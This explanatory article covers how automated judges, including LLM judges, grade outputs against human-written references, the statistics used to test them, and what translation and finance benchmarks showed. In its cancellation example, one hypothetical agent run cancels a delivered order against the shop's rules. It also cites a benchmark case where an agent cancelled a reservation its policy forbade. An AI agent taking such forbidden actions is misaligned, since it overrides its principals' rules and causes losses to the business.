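# When Human References for Individual Items Make Automated Judges Reliable, and When They Mislead

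## What is a human reference for a single item, and how does a judge use it?

Automated evaluation means using one program to grade the output of another. Developers of machine translation, summarisation and question-answering systems have used it for decades because they compare new versions of a system far more often than people could read the results. Today the grading program is often a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chat assistants. It may be grading the actions of an AI agent, an LLM that uses software tools to look up records, book flights or cancel orders. In many cases, a person has already written something for each test case: the correct answer, a good translation, or a note on what the agent ought to do. The grading program receives that text along with the output.

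An *item* is one test case, such as a sentence to translate, a question to answer or a task for an agent. The *candidate* is the output or behaviour under test. It has to respect some given material, the *source*: the original text in translation, the article in summarisation, and for an agent the customer's request together with the records and rules of the environment. The *reference* is what a person wrote for that one item to show or describe a good result. For agents it usually goes by the name of *annotation*. A *judge* takes these inputs and returns a verdict, which may be a pass or fail, a score or a preference:

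verdict = J(source, candidate, reference)

*Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) uses this form for question answering. The question, the candidate answer and the reference answer go into one prompt, and an LLM returns "true" or "false". *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the function more loosely as J(x, C), where x is the thing being evaluated and the context C can hold references, grading rubrics, worked examples or part of an agent's record. In both versions, the judge can use only these inputs and what the model learned in training. Grading without the reference, J(source, candidate), is called *reference-free*.

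### References and human labels

People also supply *human labels*, which are verdicts on candidates. The judge never sees these labels. Researchers use them to test the judge, which is called *meta-evaluation*. They run the judge on candidates that people have already graded and measure how often its verdicts match the labels, sometimes correcting for chance agreement. Unlike a reference, which can be used to judge every candidate for its item, a label applies to only one candidate.

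*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected 438 instructions, each with a response written by a person. It paired answers from a pool of models with those of one fixed baseline model, which gave 1,752 pairs. For each pair, four people chose the better answer or a tie without seeing the human-written response. If showing that response to a judge makes it agree with these annotators more often, the gain cannot come from both having relied on the same text.

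Badshah and Sajjad, by contrast, showed their three annotators the reference answer and asked them to score candidate answers partly by how well they aligned with it. This is reasonable for trivia questions with settled answers, but a wrong reference would bias the annotators and the judge in the same direction, and their agreement would not reveal the error.

Papers use different terms. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) uses "human reference standard" to mean human labels as defined above, and "gold annotation" to mean the reference.

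### Kinds of reference and the freedom they leave

The simplest reference is a short correct answer, such as a name, a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option. A good candidate must give the same answer but can word it in many ways, provided the judge can recognise it in other words. Some judges don't allow different wording. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a common baseline in which a program searches the candidate for the phrase "Final answer:" and, for multiple-choice questions, checks whether the text that follows exactly matches the reference. A model that picks the right option but presents it in another format can fail.

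A full example output differs because most of what it contains is optional. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) gives the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle" with a standard German translation and two paraphrases by linguists asked to change as much as possible while keeping the meaning. One paraphrase opens with the problems of Harlem's churches and says they silenced the bells. The other says the churches are struggling and the bells no longer ring. All three versions are valid, but a judge given only the standard translation can't tell from it which parts the headline requires and which the translator happened to choose. *Reference bias* is scoring a candidate by its similarity to those choices instead of by its quality.

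A list of criteria for the item marks what counts. *GreekBarBench* (2025), a benchmark of free-text legal questions, gives the judge annotated spans for each question that show what to assess in the answer. The rest of the answer can be organised and worded in any way. But a mistake that the list doesn't cover may go unpenalised unless the judge also checks the answer for itself.

For agents, the annotation typically states an expected action or end state. In Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, one task has a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other things, and who will settle for whichever option saves the most money if the shop can do only one. The annotation lists a single database change, the return of the bottle, and two amounts that must appear in the agent's messages. The reward is a product of two checks,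 each worth 0 or 1:

reward = (final database is identical to the expected one) × (messages contain the required information)

The agent can phrase its replies and look things up in any order, but only one result is accepted. Yao and colleagues could be this strict because they had first watched trial runs and rewritten each customer's instructions until they were satisfied that the shop's rules allowed only one outcome. A strict reference does little harm when an item has one right result, but it would reject good candidates on an item with several acceptable results.

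Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), keeps the two checks above and adds three more ways to specify a good run. These are conditions on the final state (the customer's phone service is connected), plain-language conditions on the conversation (the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem), and action matching. Action matching requires every tool call in the annotated solution to appear in the *trajectory*, the full record of the agent's steps, tool calls and results. An agent that reaches the required final state without making all of those calls therefore meets the condition on the state but fails action matching.

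### Comparing a candidate with a reference

The oldest automatic judges compare sequences of words. BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced for translation in 2002, measures how much of the candidate also occurs in the reference. In simplified form:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the candidate's single words that the reference contains, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four. A word counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference. BP is a penalty for short candidates: it equals 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference and shrinks towards 0 as the candidate gets shorter. ROUGE, which Lin published in 2004 and which researchers use mostly for summaries, asks the opposite question, how much of the reference turns up in the candidate:

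ROUGE-N = (N-word sequences that both texts share) ÷ (N-word sequences in the reference)

A variant called ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

The German headline shows that these formulas reward shared wording even when the meaning is wrong. With the standard translation as the reference, and punctuation and capitals ignored, the first paraphrase shares 9 of its 12 words with the reference, 5 of its 11 two-word sequences, 4 of 10 three-word sequences and 3 of 9 four-word sequences, for a BLEU of 0.46. The second paraphrase gets 0.29. Inserting the word *nicht* into the reference makes the translation false, because the bells then do *not* fall silent. Yet this version gets a BLEU of 0.76, and its ROUGE-1 is 1.0 because it contains every word of the reference. Developers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, where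 some of these errors average out, so it is a better guide to which of two systems translates better than to whether one sentence is right. Both formulas have the form J(candidate, reference) in the notation above. They don't take the source as input, so they can't detect that the false translation contradicts the English headline, in which the bells did fall silent.

Later metrics try to compare meaning. METEOR gives credit for synonyms. BERTScore represents words by vectors, lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each word and its context, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. Lyu and colleagues tested a version for whole texts: a language model called RoBERTa-Large turns each response into one vector, and the judge prefers the response whose vector points more nearly in the same direction as that of the human-written response. The measure is the cosine of the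 angle between vectors a and b:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

A paraphrase that shares few words with the reference can now score well. But the score still measures similarity to that one text, and the calculation still doesn't use the source.

An LLM judge can receive all three inputs in its prompt, with instructions on how to use them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the formats that most later work uses. In *single grading*, the judge scores one candidate, in this paper from 1 to 10. In *pairwise grading*, it sees two candidates and names the better one or declares a tie. Either format can include a reference. The paper's pairwise prompt for mathematics tells the judge to begin by comparing both answers with the reference answer, and to identify and correct any mistakes. In the paper's own test of this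 method, the judge model had written the reference answer itself beforehand.

Each format has drawbacks. Comparing every pair among ten systems takes 45 comparisons per item, while single grading takes ten grades, which is why *GreekBarBench* uses single grading. Lyu and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by comparing every system with the same baseline. Pairwise judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position, often the first, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the same answer won twice. Single scores may shift when developers replace the judge model, and they can miss small differences that a side-by-side comparison would show.

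The prompt also specifies what the judge should use the reference for. Lyu and colleagues instruct their judge to consult the human response when it checks whether a candidate follows the instruction, sounds natural and is factually accurate, especially with numbers. The prompt does not mention the human response for helpfulness or taste, so a judge following it has room to prefer a candidate that differs from the reference. Only a test against human labels can show whether the judge does so.

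### An example: cancelling an order

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop, "cancel my second order". The account shows two orders, one that arrived in March and one placed yesterday that the warehouse has not packed. The order page lists the newest first, so "second" could mean the later order or the one listed second. The annotator for this item wrote, "ask which order is meant before cancelling".

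In run A, the agent asks which order the customer means, learns that it is yesterday's, and cancels it. In run B, the agent looks up the history and finds that only yesterday's order can still be cancelled. Hardly anyone asks to cancel a parcel that arrived months ago, so the agent cancels yesterday's order and tells the customer which one it was. In run C, the agent picks the second line on the page, the March order, and cancels it without checking its status. Only then does it ask, "Which order did you mean?" The shop's rules forbid cancelling delivered orders, but the software does not enforce this, so the customer gets a refund for goods they already have.

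| Run | What the agent does | Judge that matches the wording | Judge that checks the order records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Asks, then cancels yesterday's order | Pass | Pass |
| B | Looks up the history, cancels the only open order | Fail | Pass |
| C | Cancels the delivered order, then asks | Pass | Fail |

A judge that matches the annotation's wording looks for a question about which order the customer means. It finds none in run B and fails the run. This is a *false rejection*, because run B doesn't follow the annotation literally but still serves its purpose, which was to keep the agent from cancelling the wrong order. In run C, the judge finds both the question and a cancellation, so it passes the run. This is a *false acceptance*, because the annotation requires the question to come before the cancellation. A judge that checks for matching phrases can easily miss the word "before".

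An annotation of the end state, "yesterday's order cancelled, March order untouched", would sort all three runs correctly. But it would have passed run C if the agent had picked yesterday's order by luck and asked afterwards, because the final records would be right. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in τ-bench, where an agent can earn full reward for a return it made without the customer's explicit confirmation, which violates the shop's policy. If this shop required explicit confirmation before every cancellation, run B would be a bad run, and the wording-matching judge would have reached the right verdict for a poor reason.

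One remedy is to tell the judge how to read the note. *SkillForge* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) grades an agent's replies to a cloud-computing provider's customers against human experts' replies in the same support tickets. The judge extracts the core action from the expert's reply, ignoring greetings and closing remarks, and treats it as one of possibly several acceptable solutions. A different reply still counts as consistent if it solves the customer's problem in line with how the ticket was finally resolved. Run B would pass under that rule only if the judge had the order history, because the conversation alone would not let it distinguish run B from a lucky guess.

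Removing the annotation does not solve the problem either. Im reports an episode from τ²-bench's airline tasks in which a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. An LLM judge that read the transcript without the annotation passed the run, but the benchmark's check, which compared the final database with the annotated one, failed it.

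## How do researchers measure whether a judge is reliable?

People who test a judge against human labels usually want it either to rank whole *systems* or to assess individual candidates. A system is a program that has produced a candidate for every item. A developer choosing between two translation programs needs a correct ranking, while a publisher who wants to print good translations without anyone reading them first needs a correct verdict on each candidate. The same judge can rank systems well and do badly on single items, because random errors average out over a test set.

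Suppose system A is 2 points better than system B on every item, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the judge's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. The judge puts A ahead only 53% of the time on a single item, but its average scores over 1,000 items put A ahead 99% of the time. Averaging doesn't remove an error that always favours the same system, such as a preference for translations worded like the reference.

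### Pass-or-fail verdicts

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the usual statistics start from four counts: good candidates that the judge accepts (a) or rejects (b), and bad candidates that it accepts (c) or rejects (d). So b counts the false rejections and c the false acceptances. With n candidates in total:

percent agreement = (a + d) ÷ n

Cohen's kappa = (agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

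balanced accuracy = ½ × [a ÷ (a + b) + d ÷ (c + d)]

Matthews correlation (MCC) = (ad − bc) ÷ √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

The expected agreement in kappa is how often the judge and the labels would agree if each kept its own pass rate but their verdicts were unrelated.

Suppose human labels mark 90 of 100 agent runs as good. A judge that accepts every run agrees with 90% of the labels. The agreement expected by chance is also 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so the judge's kappa is 0. A more selective judge accepts 80 of the 90 good runs and rejects 8 of the 10 bad ones. It agrees with only 88% of the labels, even though it catches most of the bad runs and the first judge catches none.

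| Statistic | Accepts everything, 90% of runs good | Selective judge, 90% of runs good | Selective judge, 50% of runs good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 88% | 84% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 84% | 84% |
| MCC | 0 (by convention) | 0.54 | 0.69 |

The last column applies the selective judge to a test set in which only half the runs are good. The judge makes each kind of error at the same rate as before, but kappa rises from 0.51 to 0.69, and MCC rises too. Kappas from test sets with different shares of good runs are therefore hard to compare. Balanced accuracy stays the same, but it doesn't show how often rejections are false when bad runs are rare. With 90% good runs, 10 of the selective judge's 18 rejections are false. Balanced accuracy also gives both kinds of error equal weight, even when a wrong refund costs far more than a second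 look at a good run.

None of these figures shows which kinds of items the judge gets wrong. A judge that is right on 95% of 80 easy items and 50% of 20 hard ones scores 86% overall, even though its verdicts on the hard items may be no better than chance. On a test set with equal numbers of easy and hard items, the same judge would score 72.5%. Researchers can report the two groups separately, but 20 items are too few for a precise figure. An observed 50% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

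### Scores and rankings

Many judges return a score, and the user chooses the pass mark. Researchers can evaluate such a judge without a pass mark by using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, counting ties as half. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance.

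AUROC doesn't show how much a judge's performance depends on setting the pass mark well. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, plot MCC against the pass mark for two translation raters with similar AUROC. One has a slightly higher peak, but the other's peak is much broader, so its MCC falls less when the pass mark is badly set. They chose their own rater for its broad peak because they expected human labels from a new protocol, for which a pass mark tuned on older data might be off. AUROC can also mislead when it pools different items. A judge that gives high scores to all answers to easy questions and low scores to all answers to hard ones may get a good AUROC even if it can't tell right from wrong answers to the same question.

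For ranking systems, translation researchers now use *soft pairwise accuracy* (SPA), which Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2024. Plain pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the judge puts in the same order as people do. SPA also considers how certain each ordering is:

SPA = average over all pairs of systems of (1 − |p_human − p_judge|)

Each p is the p-value of a statistical test of whether the first system is better than the second. It is near 0 for a clear win, near 1 for a clear loss and near 0.5 when the data show no clear difference. If human ratings show a clear win (p = 0.02) and the judge's scores favor the same system only slightly (p = 0.45), the judge gets 1 for that pair under plain pairwise accuracy but 0.57 under SPA. SPA doesn't measure how accurately the judge scores single items. A judge can also get a high SPA by separating strong systems from weak ones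 without ranking the best few correctly.

*Tie-calibrated pairwise accuracy*, which Deutsch and colleagues proposed in 2023, works on single items. It compares candidates for the same item two at a time:

accuracy = (pairs in the same order in both + pairs tied in both) ÷ all pairs

People often give two translations the same score, but a metric that calculates to several decimals almost never does. The method therefore treats two of the judge's scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold, chosen to give the highest accuracy. If a person scores three translations 90, 90 and 60 and the judge scores them 88, 85 and 70, the judge gets two of the three pairs right without a threshold and all three with a threshold of 5. This slightly overstates the judge's accuracy because the method uses the human labels to pick the threshold. When most human scores are ties, a judge can also do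 well by calling every pair a tie.

### The WMT25 comparison

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a regular contest for automatic raters, which include both word-matching formulas and LLM judges. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared 48 raters on 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems per pair. Professional translators had written references from scratch for 14 pairs. For a different but overlapping set of 14, annotators used the ESA protocol (error span annotation), marking each error as minor or major and then scoring the whole translation from 0 to 100. Two annotators did this for each translation, but only on the half of the items where the systems' translations differed most from each other, so we learn little about text that all systems translate alike.

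The scores below are averages over the 14 pairs with references. YiSi-1 compares word vectors with those of the reference, and chrF compares sequences of characters. TASER prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and has two versions, one with the reference and one without. The organisers prompted GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 themselves, without a reference. The two Sentinel raters are controls that lack information needed to grade properly.

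| Rater | What it receives besides the translation | Systems (SPA) | Single items (tie-calibrated accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Source | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Source, reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER-No-Ref | Source | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Claude 4 | Source | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| Sentinel-cand | Nothing | 0.572 | 0.494 |
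| Sentinel-src | Source only, without the translation | 0.509 | 0.193 |

LLM raters were the best at ranking systems, but simple comparisons with the reference did better on single items. GPT-4.1 ranked systems best of all, yet on single items it did no better than a control that was given only the translation.

Lavie and colleagues found the item-level result surprising and said it needs further analysis. They point out that they had chosen difficult source texts, that the items were paragraphs instead of sentences, so each language pair had fewer of them, and that languages and translation quality varied more than in earlier years. They also tested two possible explanations for the strength of the simple formulas at system level. Switching from SPA to plain pairwise accuracy changed almost nothing. When they left out translation systems that developers might have tuned on automatic metrics,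 COMET22, a neural network trained on human scores, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF stayed at 0.79. COMET22 had probably overrated systems tuned towards metrics of its kind. This explains part of the poor result for trained metrics, but not why LLM judges did so badly on single items.

The statistic itself may explain some of it. In English to Maasai, with the second annotator's scores as the standard, raters as different as TASER-No-Ref and the control that reads only the source all get exactly 0.673. Identical scores arise when the best threshold treats all translations as tied, so that accuracy equals the share of pairs the annotator tied. The same thing happens in English to Egyptian Arabic, where many LLM-based raters get 0.362 and BERTScore gets 0.678. Many systems had answered in Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. A formula that compares words with a reference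 in the right dialect would detect that mistake, even if an LLM judge rated the translation highly.

One such pair can change which metric has the higher average. Over the seven pairs from Czech–German to English–Icelandic, again judged against the second annotator, YiSi-1 averages 0.590 on single items and TASER-Ref 0.575. Without the Arabic pair, TASER-Ref leads by 0.598 to 0.589. The main results use only the first annotator because the second set of labels arrived too late for the full analysis. By the second annotator's scores, at least one LLM-based rater beats YiSi-1, chrF and the other simple baselines on single items in 10 of the 12 pairs that have both a reference and a second annotation. Some of these leads are only a few thousandths, and with many more LLM-based raters than simple baselines, the best LLM-based score is more likely to be high by chance. Still, the claim that simple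 formulas are better on single items holds for the average but not for most language pairs.

### Disagreement between people as a ceiling

Human labels contain errors too. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, asked professional translators to score Japanese translations of English texts under several versions of the protocol. Two people's scores for the same translation differed on average by 13 to 20 points out of 100, depending on the version. When one person scored a duplicate, knowingly or not, the new score differed from the earlier one by about 6 to 14 points. A judge that differs from one annotator by 15 points may therefore be doing as well as a second annotator.

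For this reason, researchers often treat agreement between two people as the ceiling for a judge. Lavie and colleagues report this agreement for two tasks, but not for the item-level accuracies above. One task was to find catastrophic translations, defined as those the first annotator had scored below 10. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged translations that are catastrophic with the share of catastrophic translations that are flagged. In Egyptian Arabic, the second annotator scored 98% and the best automatic raters scored 84%. In Serbian, the scores were 86% and 74%. But in Icelandic, the second annotator scored only 46%, while GPT-4.1 scored 54%.

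A judge can exceed this ceiling because both people's mistakes lower the agreement between them. If two annotators each give the right pass-or-fail verdict 90% of the time and err independently, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of candidates, while a perfect judge would agree with either of them on 90%. The automatic raters in the catastrophe test had another advantage, because the organisers chose each one's cut-off to maximise its F1.

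The other task was to mark the exact characters that contain an error. The second annotator's F1 against the first averaged 47%, compared with 13% for the best competing system. The human score ranged from 93% for Maasai, where annotators often marked the whole text as wrong, to 12% for Japanese. A low score in Japanese is weak evidence that a judge is unreliable, because another person would hardly have done better.

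Annotators can also raise their agreement by revising their scores. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2021) had three experts rate 1,600 machine-written summaries. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.41 after the first round. It rose to 0.71 after the experts reconsidered scores that were far from the others'. The second figure is a poor estimate of how well three people would agree working independently.

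### How the choice of systems and items changes the result

*SummEval* covers 100 news articles, each with summaries from 16 systems. The experts and five crowd workers rated every summary for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The researchers used these ratings to test 14 automatic metrics, including ROUGE. They compared each metric's ranking of the systems with the human ranking using Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. One unusual system can considerably change how good a metric appears. Sixteen systems make 120 pairs, so if a metric orders them all correctly except that it moves the worst system to first place, 15 pairs flip and tau falls from 1 to 0.75.

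Deutsch, Dror and Roth measured this uncertainty in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (2021) by repeatedly drawing random samples of the systems and articles, with replacement, and recalculating the correlations each time. The confidence intervals were wide, and many newer metrics were not demonstrably better than ROUGE. Their *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) proposed two changes. The first was to calculate a system's automatic score over the whole test set instead of only the articles with human ratings, since automatic scores are easy to produce. This makes the estimate more precise, although the human scores still come from the small sample. The second was to count only pairs of systems whose automatic scores are close, as they usually are when a new paper claims an improvement.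 On those pairs, ROUGE's correlation with human judgment was near zero. Much of its good reputation came from easy comparisons between very different systems.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in translation, based on a test of three reference-free neural metrics on human-rated WMT25 translations. All three put pairs of translations in the right order 56% to 58% of the time. But among the translations that people had rated best, the correlation between metric and human scores was 0.50 for MetricX-24, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. Some loss of correlation was inevitable, because these translations averaged 94 points out of 100 and differed little in quality. That does not explain the gap between the three metrics as easily, and the gap matters to anyone who uses a metric to pick the best of several good translations.

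The next contest, WMT26 (2026), covers 21 language pairs. Its human labels come from the protocol that Zouhar and colleagues tested, in which annotators see several translations of a document side by side. A new task asks raters to identify translations without errors. The organisers score it by MCC because they expect unequal numbers of translations with and without errors. The references are now corrected machine translations or model-written ones, and ten pairs in the accompanying translation contest have no reference that a person wrote or corrected. Because both the labels and the references differ from WMT25's, it will be difficult to attribute a change in results to better raters.

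Teams that entered automated judges wrote their papers before the human labels came out, so Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, could report only how their reference-free LLM judge ranked the systems. It gave machine translations corrected by people an average rank of 1.3, the best, and translations that people wrote from scratch an average rank of 13.3. They suggested that the judge might be rewarding polish or penalising translators who depart from the structure of the source. Kanojia and colleagues later analysed the human scores, which put translation from scratch first among 44 systems. The two analyses cover partly different language pairs, but the difference in rank is large enough to suggest that the judge underrates free human translation.

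The ranking that human scores produce depends on how one averages them. Kanojia and colleagues had entered their own model-written references in the translation contest. These came 13th with 75.8 points when every passage counted equally, and 20th with 67.4 points when every document did. Annotators saw each speech transcript as one passage but a software document as up to 37. Speech therefore made up 20% of the passages but 66% of the documents, and these references did worst on speech. Human corrections of machine translation rose from eighth when passages counted equally to second when documents did. A judge could therefore agree with people under one method of averaging and seem to get the order wrong under the other.

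### When the annotators saw the same reference

All these statistics assume that the human labels are an independent check on the judge. The labels aren't independent if the annotators relied on the same reference the judge receives, as in Badshah and Sajjad's question-answering study.

If 10 of 100 trivia questions have wrong references and a model answers all 100 correctly, a judge that compares answers with the references will wrongly reject 10 answers, so its true accuracy is 90%. Annotators who trust the references reject the same 10, so the judge's measured agreement with them is 100% and its kappa is 1. A reference-free judge that knows all the answers accepts all 100. It agrees with the annotators on 90%, and its kappa is 0, like that of the judge that accepted every agent run. The test therefore ranks the judge with 10 errors above the judge with none, and adding more questions of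 the same kind would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

Even a correct reference can make a judge seem more reliable than it is. If a sentence has many good translations, showing annotators one of them as the reference can lead them to rate other wordings lower, and a judge that also favors the reference's wording will agree with them.

Blind annotation avoids the problem. Lyu and colleagues hid the human-written response from their annotators, and ESA annotators compare the translation with the source. It is less clear whether WMT26's side-by-side protocol avoids the problem, because one of the translations on the screen may be human. Zouhar and colleagues found that a stronger translation on the screen had a very small but consistent effect on the others' scores.

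But annotators without a reference may not know the answer to a difficult question, so their labels can contain a different kind of error. To measure the reference's influence, researchers can have two groups label the same candidates, one with the reference and one without, and see whether the judge agrees more with the group that had it. Experts can then check the disputed candidates against the source. They should also check a random sample of the candidates on which everyone agreed, since the judge and both groups may share an error.

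## When does a reference make an LLM judge more accurate?

To grade an answer without a reference, a judge has to work out what a correct answer would contain. With a reference, it mainly has to compare two texts. A reference should therefore help most on items that the judge could not solve alone.

In one example from BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions introduced in *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering et al., 2025), a company leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. It pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of March in both 2024 and 2025. The task is to work out how the lease affects its 2023 accounts. Accounting rules allow a simple treatment for low-value items such as telephones, which spreads the total of $21,000 evenly over the two years. The nine months in 2023 therefore cost $7,875, and because the company has paid only $3,000 of that, it records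 another $4,875 as owed. A judge that overlooks the simple treatment may accept a fluent answer that records the telephones as an asset. With a reference that ends in $4,875, the judge only needs to notice that the candidate answer ends in a different figure.

The size of the gain depends on how many items the judge can solve. Let s be that share. Suppose that without a reference the judge gives the right verdict on a proportion a of candidates for the items it can solve and a lower proportion b for the rest, and that with a reference it is right on a proportion r of both. Then

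gain = r − [s × a + (1 − s) × b]

With r = 95%, a = 90% and b = 60%, the reference raises accuracy by 20 points for a judge that can solve half the items, but by only 8 points for one that can solve 90% of them.

### A test on questions with correct answers

Krumdick and colleagues combined their finance questions, written by financial analysts, with 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' conversational benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response as correct, incorrect or unsure, and the researchers dropped the 14% that received no clear verdict.

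Five of the six models then graded the responses with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human reference. Each judge had also answered the questions, so the researchers could separate those it had solved from those it had failed. The table gives Cohen's kappa between judge and annotators for single grading, as reported in the paper's April 2026 revision.

| Judge | All items: none | All items: self-written | All items: human | Failed items: none | Failed items: self-written | Failed items: human |
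|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The human reference helped every judge, but far more on the items the judge had failed. Kappa rose by 0.47 to 0.65 on those items, compared with 0.12 to 0.23 on the items the judge had solved. Without a reference, the verdicts on failed items were close to chance. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the annotators more when it had a human reference than GPT-4o did without one.

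With the human reference, GPT-4o's kappa is higher on questions it had failed (0.81) than on those it had solved (0.59), probably because the share of good candidates, which affects kappa, differs between the two groups. The reference raises F1 from 0.34 to 0.84 on failed questions, but only from 0.83 to 0.86 on solved ones. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because GPT-4o had failed only about 60 of the 200 questions. The confidence interval around the kappa of 0.81 is ±0.13, and kappa was 0.67 with a reworded prompt.

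The pattern also holds when the judge compares a correct response with an incorrect one. On questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, its kappa rose from 0.30 without a reference to 0.83 with a human reference.

### References that the judge writes itself

A cheaper option is to let the judge answer the question first and use that answer as the reference. This gives the judge more time on the problem but no new knowledge. GPT-4o's own answers raised its overall kappa slightly, from 0.47 to 0.52, but did not help on the questions it had answered incorrectly. In pairwise grading, its kappa on those questions fell from 0.30 to 0.16. A judge that compares candidates with its own wrong answer may reject the correct one.

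Self-written references raise Phi 4's overall kappa from 0.27 to 0.47, which looks like a counterexample. But its kappa barely changes within either group, staying just below 0.5 on questions it solved and near 0 on those it failed. With the references, Phi 4 most likely rejected more answers to the questions it had failed. Most of those answers were wrong, so rejecting more of them raises overall agreement even if Phi 4 still can't tell which are right.

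Self-written references are also often wrong. MT-Bench came with references written by GPT-4 for its mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found flaws in 15 of the 40. Some had the wrong answer, and others reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. One gives the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as zero because of a sign error, although the area is 3. The researchers corrected all 15 before running their experiment.

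A model can write a useful reference if a person checks it. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges reached an overall kappa of 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answer and 0.69 with the human-written reference. A reference from a different question gave 0.50, so the gain doesn't come from the extra text in the prompt. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a reference's correctness matters more than who wrote it. The 0.08 gap between the human and GPT-4o references may not reflect quality, because the annotators had graded the responses against the human reference.

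### What the annotators saw

This is the problem of shared references from the previous section. Krumdick and colleagues told their annotators to grade only against the reference, and to treat it as correct even if they found an error in it. A response with the right final answer but conflicting intermediate steps counted as incorrect. The judge's prompt likewise described the reference as always correct. A judge with the human reference therefore did nearly the same task as the annotators, while a judge without it also had to guess how strictly they had marked.

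Some of the gain in kappa must come from this shared standard. The gain on items the judge had solved is a rough estimate of that part, because the judge needed little extra knowledge there. GPT-4o gained 0.13 on those items and 0.65 on the ones it had failed, so the shared standard probably explains only a small part of the larger gain.

Wrong references can bias this estimate, though. If a reference is wrong and GPT-4o's answer is right, the annotators mark GPT-4o as wrong, and the question joins the group it "failed". Reference errors therefore collect in the group where the reference seems to help most, and as in the earlier trivia example, they favour a judge that follows the reference.

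There are probably few such items, since the analysts spent about an hour writing, cleaning and verifying each question with its answer. But their references do contain small errors. One published example uses a property value of $550,744,248.99 where the question gives $550,750,000, and its second part reports a ratio of 33.24% that should be 33.26%. Neither error changes the answer to the nearest percent. Labels from experts who worked without the references would show how much of the effect remains, but the study has none.

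Other work on short answers has the same limitation. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) told human graders to count an answer as correct if it meant the same as one of the reference answers. Badshah and Sajjad report that models that had failed a question could still judge other answers to it accurately once they had the reference. This fits the proposed mechanism, but the annotators in that study had also seen the reference.

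### Too much credit without a reference

LLM judges tend to accept incorrect answers when they have no reference answer. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found this pattern in tests across three languages. They first checked what each judge knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt included a reference answer and where it appeared. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of correct-or-incorrect decisions in some settings.

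The 85% figure is the extreme case, and a reversed decision isn't necessarily a better one. Kranti and Vajjala compared a subset of the verdicts with human annotations and found that the changes generally brought the judges into closer agreement with the annotators. This is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Judges also grade generously when there is no single correct answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) examined 12 judge models that rated single responses to general requests. Their scores clustered near the top of the scale and changed from one run to the next. The paper attributes this to most responses looking strong in isolation. A reference could give the judge something to compare each response with, but the experiment did not test that.

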